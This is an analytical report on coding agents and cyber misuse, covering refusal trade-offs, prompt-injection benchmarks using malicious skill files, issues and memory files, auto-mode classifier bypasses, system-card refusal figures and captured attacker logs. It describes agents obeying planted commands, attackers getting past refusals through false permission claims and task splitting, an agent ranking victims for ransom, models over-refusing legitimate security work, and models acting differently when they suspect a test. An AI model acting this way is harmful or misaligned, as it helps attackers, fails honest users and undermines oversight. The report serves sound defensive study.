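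For the cloud storage request, the experts judged that the model would do a meaningful part of an attack with moderate potential harm. They also thought the request had limited defensive value and that few legitimate users would make it. Those judgements don't depend on the opening statement, so a policy based on them would treat both versions alike.

Consistency isn't always an improvement, though. It would make sense for an agent to believe a user who openly announces a malicious purpose, but to give little weight to a claim of good intentions, because attackers have every reason to make one.

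The framework also judges one request at a time. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can therefore defeat it by splitting the task across several requests. Their paper is mainly a proposal for writing policies, and they base their case for it on expert judgement about example requests.

### How many honest testers get refused

Honest users receive most of the refusals when attacks are rare. In an invented example, an agent handles 100,000 security-testing sessions, of which 100 are malicious. If it refuses 90% of the malicious sessions and 2% of the legitimate ones, it makes 90 correct refusals and 1,998 wrong ones.

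| | Refused | Not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate sessions | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only about 4% of the refusals are correct. For half to be correct, the agent could refuse at most 90 of the 99,900 legitimate sessions, a false refusal rate of 0.09%.

The policy could still be worthwhile, even though it makes about 22 wrong refusals for every correct one, if stopping an attack prevents more than 22 times the harm that a wrong refusal causes. That is easier to believe of an attack on a power station than of an attempt to deface a hobby website. This threshold holds only if refused attackers give up. If half of them get through by rewording the request, an attack would have to be twice as harmful for the policy to be worthwhile.

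The best argument for treating some targets more strictly is that attackers may make up a larger share of the sessions aimed at them. If 100 of 2,000 sessions aimed at power companies were malicious, the same agent would make 90 correct refusals and only 38 wrong ones. Only the developers could measure whether attackers' share is larger, and even they would have trouble telling who had permission.

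The models in the Gray Swan test were far less accurate than the invented agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 74%, on the paper's measure of usefulness to security teams, which multiplies a model's success rate on the dummy pages by the share of those pages it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13%. But Jones and colleagues attribute Gemini's score to a general reluctance to refuse, which also makes it more useful to attackers.

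Safeguards against misuse have already disrupted some legitimate research. *MobileCybench* (2026) measures how well agents find weaknesses in mobile software. Anthropic's safeguards interrupted its two Claude Code agents 86 times across 66 runs. The provider's software blocked the work, rather than the model refusing it, but a researcher loses the work either way. With Claude Opus 4.8, the block ended 20 of the 24 affected runs. In 11 of the 66 runs, the agent still produced a working exploit, because it had saved the exploit before the block or continued afterwards.

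## Tests of harmful instructions found in project files

An agent that obeys the wrong person can harm honest users far more than one that refuses too readily. When a programmer asks for a bug fix, the project files may contain a stranger's instructions, and the agent may follow them as if the programmer had written them. This is called prompt injection. It is often over-compliance too, because the agent had reason to question an instruction the user never gave.

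The agent should still fix the bug, so a full test has to record whether it did and whether any harm occurred.

### Why agents take direction from files

An agent that ignored every instruction in a file would be close to useless. Project documentation explains which packages to install and how to run the tests. Many teams also keep a memory file, such as CLAUDE.md, with standing instructions for the agent. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) points out that agents load these files at the start of every session and treat them as trusted guidance. A bug report, or "issue", often comes from someone the user has never met, but when the user tells the agent to fix it, the agent has to do roughly what the issue asks.

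The agent therefore has to judge whether the user would want each instruction followed. Suppose a project's set-up notes list four packages to install. Three are well known, and an outside contributor added the fourth last week. All four lines look the same, and the tests may not run unless all four are installed.

The input format does little to separate a user's instructions from the contents of project files, because everything arrives as text in one context window. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, but the ranking is only a learned tendency, and nothing enforces it the way an operating system stops one user from opening another's files. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI argues that agents can't reliably tell text from instructions and that training can't remove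 the problem. Training clearly affects how often the problem occurs, though, because models differ widely in how often they obey planted text.

### Malicious skill files

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Programmers share skills through public registries and copy them between projects, usually without checking them as they would a new software library.

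In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how two agents, Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3 Flash) and Qwen Code (running Qwen3-Coder-Plus), respond to malicious skill files. They took 471 harmful commands from a public library that security teams use to test their own defences, and had six language models each write an innocent description of every command, producing 2,826 skill files. The user always made the same harmless request, to build a simple web application. Both agents could run commands without asking for permission, and each run lasted at most two minutes.

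Gemini CLI complied with the harmful command in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs, and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figures count runs that a majority of three judging models marked as compliant. The higher figures add runs that the majority vote missed but where the agent clearly committed to the command. The rates varied little with the model that wrote the description.

These rates measure stated intent. A run counted as a success if the agent said it would run the command or said it had done so. A separate check for signs that the command had run confirmed this in only one of the 5,629 completed runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the restricted test environment, which tended to cut the agent off after it had announced the step. That probably explains many of the cases, but the agent selects its next action again on every pass, so it can still open the script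 after announcing the step and then not go ahead.

The user's request may also have raised the rates. The user told the agent to read the whole project, find out which skills were available and carry out the necessary steps, which gave it more latitude than most programmers' requests do.

The other 843 runs show why attacks failed.

| What the agent did | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the instruction | 44 | 377 |
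| Mentioned it but neither agreed nor declined | 50 | 186 |
| Declined it as irrelevant to the task | 0 | 74 |
| Declined it as unsafe | 17 | 95 |

Only 112 runs, or 1.99% of all completed runs, contained an explicit safety refusal. In half of the 843 runs, the agent never mentioned the instruction, and in another 28% it mentioned the instruction and moved on. This kind of luck may not last, because a more thorough agent would read the file properly and follow the instruction unless it also became more suspicious.

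Declining a step as irrelevant is more promising, because the agent only has to judge whether the step helps with what the user wanted and doesn't have to recognise an attack. Qwen Code sometimes did this, and it complied with only 38.5% of the commands that send data off the machine, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI. Each rate comes from about 65 runs. However, an attacker can try to make the step look relevant.

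### What the judges' disagreement does to the Qwen figure

The Gemini figure varies little across the three judging models, all small open ones, at 88%, 96% and 97%. The Qwen Code figure varies much more with the same judges, at 22%, 72% and 95%.

The three-judge version of kappa, the agreement statistic used earlier for refusal labels, was 0.51 for Gemini CLI and −0.06 for Qwen Code. Pairs of judges gave the same label to a Qwen Code run about 51% of the time, slightly less than the roughly 53% expected by chance.

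Taking a majority vote doesn't fix this. With one lenient judge and one strict one, the judge in the middle mostly decides, and the majority figure of 71.6% is almost identical to the middle judge's 72.3%. If the judges had labelled runs at random, each at its own rate, the share with at least two votes for success would have been

$$ab + ac + bc - 2abc \approx 0.75,$$

where $a = 0.948$, $b = 0.723$ and $c = 0.224$. So a plausible-looking majority figure is no evidence that the judges could read the transcripts.

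A human check provides better evidence. One of the researchers labelled 180 of the disputed Qwen runs without seeing the votes, and those labels matched the majority with a kappa of 0.85, so the majority was far better than random. Applying the researcher's labels to all the disputed runs gives an overall rate of 70.9% (95% confidence interval 65.6% to 75.7%). The judges seem to have used different thresholds. Qwen Code often acknowledged the instruction and then turned to the coding without clearly committing itself. A rate in the low seventies is reasonable if one accepts this researcher's reading of those runs, but a stricter reader could defend a much lower one.

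### Malicious issues

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested instructions planted in GitHub issues and in material connected to them. It used 696 malicious variants of six legitimate issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests, covering four kinds of harm and six formats, such as comments and PDFs. Each variant was run on six combinations of agent and model. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* reports that the agents carried out the unsafe action, a stricter standard than stating an intent to do so, in 2,776 of 4,176 runs (66.5%).

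Vaughan (2026), in a commentary also titled *IssueTrojanBench*, gives success rates of 79.2% for Codex Desktop, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code. The differences seem to come entirely from the models. The rate was 84.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 41.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The totals fit a design in which Codex Desktop ran two GPT models, Claude Code ran Sonnet, and Cursor ran all three. If each model behaved the same way in every agent, GPT-5.4 must have had a rate of 73.6% to produce Codex Desktop's average. Cursor's average would then be

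$$\frac{84.8 + 73.6 + 41.1}{3} = 66.5,$$

which is the published figure.

Singh and colleagues also conclude that rejections came almost entirely from the models. Vaughan reports that the model refused explicitly in 83% of the 1,400 runs where the attack failed, and distrusted the source of the instruction in 17%. The agents' own defences, including Codex Desktop's sandbox and approval settings, stopped none of the attacks. Marking outside text as data didn't prevent them either.

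Attacks that installed an unknown package succeeded 96.6% of the time, compared with 84.7% for those that loosened the agent's own security rules, 59.8% for those that hid scripts to run again later, and 24.9% for those that overloaded the machine. Programmers install packages every day but seldom overload their machines on purpose, so these results fit the earlier argument that a rule that judges each step separately does worst when the harmful step looks ordinary.

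Explicit refusals made up about 28% of all runs in this test, compared with 2% in the skill-file test. The two tests used different models, which may explain the whole gap. But an agent also has better reason to trust a skill, which is meant to be followed, than a comment from a stranger.

The 4,176 runs provide less evidence than 4,176 independent runs would, because many were in effect repeats. Five of the six formats had exactly the same success rate, 72.2%, and Vaughan reports that superficial changes to the variants did not change the results. If the seed issue, the kind of harm and the agent–model combination fully determined each result, there would be only $6 \times 4 \times 6 = 144$ independent results, and the margin of error on the 66.5% would be about 8 percentage points rather than 1.4. Neither margin accounts for the uncertainty from testing only two projects.

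### The user's request and the harness

*IssueTrojanBench* used a single developer prompt, and the skill-file test used a single request. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) varied the request. It placed harmful instructions in a configuration file for the first task below and in a test file for the other two. The table shows attack success rates for the plainest version of each request.

| Request | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
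|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the environment | 31.0% | 25.0% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| Run the tests | 51.3% | 45.0% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Fix a bug | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

With GPT-5.4 in Codex, attacks through a test file succeeded ten times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when they asked for a bug fix. The percentages imply only about 40 runs per cell, but chance can't plausibly explain that gap. It also can't easily explain why attacks on the same model succeeded 51.3% of the time in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode.

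This complicates the finding that only the model matters. A harness that blocks nothing can still affect which files the model reads and what instructions surround them. In *IssueTrojanBench*, the user's task led the agent to the malicious issue, so the harness may have had less opportunity to affect the result.

Some planted files have little measurable effect. Santos de Moura and Güler gave Claude Code and OpenCode malicious memory files meant to make them write insecure code. Across 36 tasks, the share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Those extremes amount to only two or three tasks, so a moderate effect is still possible. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 5.5, named the memory file in about two-thirds of its final messages to the user, while OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning. Some agents flagged the file as an attack and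 still wrote vulnerable code.

All these rates apply only when a harmful file is already in the project. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that confirmed 157 of 98,380 public skills as malicious, about one in 630.

Files can also mislead agents when nobody has planted anything in them. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan of text files that companies publish for AI agents to read. On 120 sites, the files pointed to packages or domain names that no one had registered. The researchers registered a few of them, and within an hour a machine had run their harmless code.

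### Automatic approval

When an agent obeys a planted instruction, the harness can still block its command. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them closely.

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a safety classifier checks each tool call instead of the user. It is meant to block destructive actions and those that reach outside the user's environment. If it blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, an agent that can't make progress goes back to asking the user about everything. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), the classifier treats the project folder as trusted. A malicious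 skill would also sit in that folder. The mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, as Anthropic had announced a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Anthropic argues that AI should review Claude Code's actions because people are worse at it. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.8% of the time with automatic review and 19.0% with full access.

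In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that Claude Code and Codex, in their automatic modes, could run an attacker's program while checking an outside library for security problems. In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a malicious website got Claude Code to run his code in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

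Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes his paraphrase of the reply, in which auto mode is a convenience feature with "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic had already said when it announced the new default that the mode reduces risk without eliminating it.

Zero successes in 720 runs and Rehberger's 60% to 80% success rate can both be correct. Repeating each scenario ten times adds little variety. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with up to about 4% of attacks working. Attackers also don't choose at random. Rehberger looked for an attack that worked on this particular product, then measured how reliably it worked.

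## What developers report about their own agents

Developers test their models for misuse before release and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. They know what their policies forbid, and they can test a model with its other safeguards switched off, which outsiders often can't. But they also choose and grade the tests themselves, and they have a commercial interest in good results.

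Anthropic's system cards are especially useful because they use the same harness to measure how often Claude refuses malicious tasks and how often it succeeds at legitimate ones. A refusal rate alone, such as codex-1's 97% on OpenAI's malware test, doesn't show how much the refusals hinder legitimate work.

### Anthropic's Claude Code test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a test with 122 prompts in Claude Code. Half are requests for things Anthropic's usage policy prohibits, such as malware, code that floods a website with traffic, or software that monitors people without their consent. The other half are requests for sensitive but permitted tasks, such as running network reconnaissance tools, testing a website for vulnerabilities, or analysing the results of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system).

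Anthropic ran each prompt ten times. The model had Claude Code's standard tools and system prompt, but not the additional safeguards that the released product may have, so the test measures the model's own refusals.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and command line. The test's 112 harmful tasks cover surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse.

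| Model | Claude Code: malicious tasks refused | Claude Code: success on legitimate tasks | Computer use: malicious tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 93.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84.68% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 81.70% |

Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate of the four models in Claude Code and the highest in computer use. Its gains over Opus 4.8 in computer use came mostly from tasks that involved compiling information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents, which are rarer in programming. A model's refusal rate in one kind of agent is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another.

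Anthropic had already seen a similar problem in pilot tests of Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, where the model helped with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in that setting. The tests are evidence that refusals learned in chat don't fully carry over to tool use.

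Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the next Opus model, reports that it assisted with dual-use and benign security tasks at the highest rate of any model in the comparison and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. If the comparison included Opus 5 and Opus 5's refusal rate had barely changed, Opus 5.5 refused less than about 89% of the malicious requests.

### What the extra refusals cost

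Sonnet 5 refused malicious tasks in Claude Code most often, but it also failed far more of the legitimate ones. Anthropic likewise reports in Sonnet 5's card that the model refused malicious requests "much more reliably" than Sonnet 4.6 but refused too many legitimate ones.

Sonnet 5 failed 8.45% of the legitimate tasks. That is an upper limit on its false refusal rate, because an agent can also fail a task it attempts. Most of the failures were probably refusals, though, since the other three models completed nearly all of the same tasks.

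Compared with Opus 5, Sonnet 5 refused 3.37 percentage points more of the malicious tasks and failed 8.27 points more of the legitimate ones. If a share $m$ of security tasks is malicious, the number of additional legitimate tasks that fail for each additional malicious task refused is

$$\frac{8.27}{3.37} \times \frac{1-m}{m} \approx 2.45 \times \frac{1-m}{m}.$$

The result is about 2,450 if one security task in 1,000 is malicious, and 22 if one in ten is. The stricter model would be a terrible choice for the general public in the first case, but it might be sensible for users already under suspicion.

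OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The model's refusal rate can therefore depend on who is asking. This helps only to the extent that OpenAI flags the right people, and an attacker with a new account starts without a record.

Developers can sometimes make a model handle harmful requests more safely without making it less useful for legitimate ones. Mythos 5 refused slightly more of the malicious tasks than Opus 5 and still succeeded at 99.64% of the legitimate ones. OpenAI also reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones. A model that understands requests better can improve on both measures, as long as the requests contain enough information to distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones.

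A model that rarely refuses benign requests in general use may still refuse many in security work. Sonnet 5 refused none of Anthropic's 300 benign questions about elections, but it would have refused a security tester's benign requests much more often.

### How much 61 prompts can show

The gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on malicious tasks equals about two of the 61 prompts. Running each prompt ten times shows how consistently a model responds to it, but not how the model would respond to other malicious requests. The margin of error on Opus 5's 89% would be about 2.5 percentage points if all 610 runs were independent, but about 8 points if the model refused each prompt either all ten times or never.

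The four refusal rates are therefore too close together to rank. The evidence that Sonnet 5 has a problem with legitimate tasks is stronger, because its failures add up to about five prompts' worth of runs, while Opus 5's add up to about one run.

None of the Claude Code rates in the table corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 610. Anthropic may have left out some runs, or it may have averaged over several settings, as it did for computer use, where it combined results with and without the model's reasoning mode.

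Comparing different cards is riskier still. Anthropic warns that its results for earlier models differ from those in previous cards because it has updated the test. It also ran a separate "agentic coding" test alongside the Claude Code one for its Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards, but the Opus 5 card has only the Claude Code test. A chart made from each card's headline figure would mix changes in the models with changes in the tests. The four rates above avoid this problem because they all come from one card.

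With Opus 5, Anthropic relaxed its cyber safeguards to let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which it had blocked for Claude Fable 5. A policy change like this can turn a correct block into a mistake even if the model stays the same.

Anthropic describes examples of the prompts but doesn't publish the full set. Withholding it is useful because published prompts could end up in training data and make later models look safer than they are. But outsiders then can't check how blatant the malicious prompts are, or whether Anthropic, which is reporting on its own models, put the borderline ones in the right half.

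That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't mean the company hides bad results, since it did publish the finding that Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate of the models it compared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published the same day, reported that the model had achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, a set of thousands of simulated scenarios. The two results are compatible because the audit covers much more than malicious coding requests, including whether a model takes actions that are hard to reverse. The narrower test is the better guide to whether Claude Code will write malware.

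Grading is another reason to doubt safeguard scores. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noticed that some of these scores had fallen in the card for Anthropic's November 2026 models, but suspected that the model was often right and the grading rubric wrong. Outside readers can't easily check this without the prompts and answers.

The models may also treat a test differently from real work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to say they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might refuse more because it expects to be graded, or refuse less because it assumes that nobody will get hurt.

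### The model and the product

A refusal rate for the model alone doesn't describe what customers experience. Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Malicious users and honest security testers who choose Opus 5.5 may therefore never reach that model, which has the low refusal rate and the high success rate.

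The difference is even greater for Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A test without those safeguards gives both products the same score, although Fable blocks security work that approved users of Mythos can do.

Measured false refusal rates can therefore be much lower than the rates users experience. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses of Fable. A model that completes 99.8% of legitimate tasks in testing could still be part of a product that blocks many of the same tasks.

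Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also released GPT-5.3-Codex with automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced abilities. A high refusal rate can make a product look worse than it is if legitimate users with special access are treated differently. If classifiers catch many of the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, a low refusal rate can make the product look more dangerous than it is.

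### How OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's card for Astra covers some of what Anthropic's Claude Code test leaves out. Its agent tests assess the safety of a model's actions as well as its final response. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at recognising harm in agents' tasks and avoiding harmful actions.

OpenAI based these tests on difficult conversations from its own products, many of them chosen because earlier models handled them badly. The failure rates therefore don't estimate how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards because its policies, graders and test sets change.

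In one set of tests for deliberate jailbreaks, OpenAI used attacking models to generate a fixed set of prompts about biological threats, violence and cybersecurity, aimed at getting past its earlier models. Astra refused these prompts at high rates, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused them at lower rates.

Some of that gap would exist even if Astra were no more robust. Suppose two models each resist 90% of attacks but fail on mostly different ones. If a developer collects only the attacks that beat the older model and tries them on both, the older model will score 0% and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models should be expected to score lower for this reason. To check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacking model that had not contributed to Astra's training data.

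A test with adaptive attackers avoids much of this problem. The attackers talk to the model over several turns, read its answers and change their approach. OpenAI gives them a budget of $n$ attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. If the attempts are independent and $p_i$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds on harmful task $i$, then the model's score over $N$ tasks is

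$$D(n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^n.$$

Astra also did better than earlier OpenAI models on this measure. These attackers played no part in its training, so the improvement is more convincing than a high score on the fixed set.

An average refusal rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed across prompts. Opus 5's rate of 89% in Claude Code leaves about 67 of 610 runs without a refusal. With 61 malicious prompts each run ten times, those runs could come from as few as seven prompts, with the model refusing the other 54 every time, or they could include at least one run of every prompt. An attacker who can ask again would have a much easier time in the second case. Anthropic could show which case is closer by publishing the number of prompts that the model refused in all ten runs.

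OpenAI's prompt injection figures show how much a test's design can affect the result. In its automated tests of instructions planted in outside material, Astra's rate of resisting them rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems with simulated attacks, used 1,810 selected attacks on coding agents and other agents. It estimated that, given 15 attempts, at least one attack would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

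Repeated attempts alone don't account for the difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 3%. Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist, and its test also counts scenarios, whereas OpenAI's main figure averages over single queries. OpenAI could accurately say that the model resists more than 99% of attacks or that it fails in about one scenario in twelve.

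### Open requests and disguised ones

The high refusal rates in system cards are consistent with the high attack success rates that outside researchers report. In DecompBench, Opus 5 refused 96.4% of tasks when given them whole, a higher rate than Anthropic reports, but only 14.6% when the same tasks were split into steps.

Anthropic's results suggest that its malicious prompts are easy to distinguish from its legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious prompts and at most 0.18% of the legitimate ones, a difference of at least 88.8 percentage points. For any rule that judges requests one at a time, that difference can't exceed the total variation distance between the two groups, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the prompts are typical of the requests they represent, the distance must therefore be about 0.89 or more. An attacker who divides a harmful task well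 tries to make the pieces as similar as possible to legitimate requests, so the refusal rate on Anthropic's prompts can't be used to predict how the model will respond to them.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 attackers state a harmful task openly and the agent refuses 97 of them. About 39 of those 97 then divide the task into steps, and the agent refuses only 15% of the divided versions. Another 33 attackers therefore get past its refusals, for a total of 36. The 97% refusal rate on open requests is accurate, yet more than a third of attackers get help. Some of these 36 would still fail because the agent made mistakes or a separate safeguard stopped them.

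Anthropic's description of its Claude Code misuse test doesn't mention harmful tasks split into parts or attackers who adapt. The Opus 5 card does include coding tests with adaptive attackers, but those tests cover prompt injection, so they don't measure how the agent responds when the user is the attacker and keeps trying.

Anthropic's election tests come closer to testing gradual misuse. Opus 5 declined all 300 prompts that openly broke Anthropic's rules. A separate set of 120 simulated conversations started with milder requests and escalated, including a scenario that involves writing code to help clone an elected official's voice. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of these conversations. The nine-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of escalation, because the scenarios and scoring also differ, but outside studies of agents also found that models did worse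 against gradual misuse.

Anthropic also found that Opus 5 more consistently recognised when a harmless-looking part of a request could serve a harmful purpose. In one case, it declined to write social media posts reacting to a debate in the voices of invented people, because the posts could become templates for a fake grassroots campaign. That request contained a clearer hint of misuse than programming tasks usually do.

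OpenAI has tested Astra on conversations where the danger usually becomes clear only from the whole exchange. It also tested the model with a system that combines safety signals from several conversations. An agent would need this kind of memory to connect the parts of a divided task. Those tests concern self-harm and violence, where the user who shows warning signs is often the person at risk or the one planning the harm. Someone who splits a cyberattack into separate requests has more reason to hide how they are connected.

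## Attackers' logs and incident reports

Developers' tests use invented attackers. Real attackers sometimes leave logs of what they asked an agent to do and how it responded, and developers publish reports on some of the misuse they catch. These logs and reports show that coding agents have helped with real break-ins, but they don't show how often agents prevent them.

### A thousand sessions from one attacker

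The most detailed public case dates from June 2026. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a server that an attacker had broken into and was using to launch further attacks. The server's owner copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning up the machine, and the researchers analysed the copy. The attacker ran Claude Code and Codex on the server, so the folder held complete records of more than 1,000 sessions, including his prompts, the agents' tool calls and the models' reasoning. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least a generation old when the report came out.

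The recovered files document breaches of at least 14 companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker used Claude for almost all of the hacking. The unskilled attacker often gave short, vague instructions, and Claude looked for exposed services, wrote code to exploit them and collected the data. He was also careless, at one point asking Claude to edit his CV, which had his full name on it.

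This case complicates the earlier argument that splitting a task helps experts more than novices because someone has to plan the steps. The attacker mostly left the planning to Claude, giving it broad aims and claiming that everything was part of an authorised security test. A false claim of permission can be more useful to a novice than a well-divided task, since the agent can know the aim and still help.

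The count of 14 breaches may be wrong. It comes from the recovered material, and Claude itself wrote a report on each successful target. Anthropic has found that Claude overstated its successes in another campaign. Claude is unlikely to have invented the breaches, though, because the folder also contained attack tools and other traces. The logs don't confirm that the attacker made any money.

### What the ten violations measure

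Across those sessions, Claude raised nine policy violations and Codex raised one. The attacker got past most of them by describing the request differently and repeating his claim that he had permission.

Most of the violations came when he asked how to profit from the stolen data. Help Net Security reports that the agents often recognised that authorised testers don't do this, but he eventually got a list of options that included extortion and selling the data. In one session, Claude ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay. HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities*, a repost of another outlet's article, says that requests to target individuals and families also drew many of the refusals.

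A claim of permission is least convincing for requests like these, because a company can hire someone to break into its network but is unlikely to pay them to sell its data to criminals. The agents seem to have objected mainly when the request no longer fitted the attacker's cover story, which is better than reacting to alarming words, but by then the attacker already had the data.

A policy violation isn't necessarily a refusal, so ten violations in 1,000 sessions don't establish a refusal rate of about 1%. Help Net Security calls the violations "blocks", which can come from separate software, and the count may leave out refusals that the model wrote as ordinary messages. HEAL Security says that Codex tended to refuse direct hacking tasks more than Claude did. Codex had only one recorded violation, so if this secondhand account is right, most of its refusals must be missing from the count.

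The number of sessions is also uncertain. The attacker had stolen the Claude installation from a software developer, and it still contained sessions from the developer's own website projects. OALABS Research gives the same figure, more than 1,000, both for all the sessions it collected and for the attacker's alone. That figure may therefore include some of the developer's harmless work, along with the attacker's CV. The sessions aren't independent either, because once the attacker found a description that worked, he could use it again.

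### Logs from other attackers' machines

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, published a study of a wider collection of logs. Coding agents record the user's prompts on the computer where they run, and Talos gathered these records from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the records online.

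Talos sorts the activity into writing malicious software, running criminal campaigns on a larger scale, and looking for vulnerabilities. It does not say how many logs it has, how many people produced them or what share of requests the agents declined. Its conclusion that guardrails "did not provide much protection" is therefore a judgement based on reading the logs. Talos also usually doesn't name the model involved, so readers can't tie its findings to particular versions.

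The individual cases are more informative, and they are less one-sided than the conclusion. In five of them, the model objected at some point.

| User | How the model responded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of a network of hijacked devices | Built a traffic-flooding tool, then objected repeatedly | The user already had the basic tool |
| Bulk-mail operator | Objected to the mailing list, then accepted an unverified claim about it | The model helped to build and run the system |
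| Attacker targeting apps on Telegram | Declined | The user switched to a model without refusals, which did the work |
| Novice bug hunters | Often asked for proof of permission | Repeating the claim was sometimes enough |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Refused some attacks and carried out others | About 1.9 million password guesses, none successful |
| Operators of an automated intrusion toolkit | Little or no objection | Several compromises, mainly in Southeast Asia |

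The first user said he was testing defences on his home network. The model asked about the target and then built the tool. It began to object only after he had mentioned Android televisions and started removing a login check. He appeared to control nearly 2,000 of these devices. The model's refusals to fix and extend the tool slowed him down, but he already had something usable from the early steps.

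The bulk-mail case is the clearest example of over-compliance in the study. The model had correctly pointed out that the recipients might have no relationship with the sender and that the subject lines implied they did. When the user claimed that the recipients had once signed up to his site, the model reversed its view and made up a harmless reason for the other companies' names on the datasets. The conversation already gave it enough reason to doubt the claim, so more context would not have fixed the problem. The harm was deceptive mail, though, which is very different from a network intrusion.

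The Telegram attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade the first model before he gave up. The replacement model did the work quickly, and in at least one case the agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. A refusal can only delay an attacker who has a capable alternative. The delay may still matter if it gives defenders time or if the alternative is worse, but in this case the replacement seems to have been good enough.

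The intrusion toolkit is the closest real-world counterpart to DecompBench. Its operators spread each campaign across more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. The lack of objections fits the theory that agents comply when each sees only a harmless-looking part of the task. But Talos doesn't report how many steps the agents attempted or how many campaigns failed, so we can't calculate a success rate.

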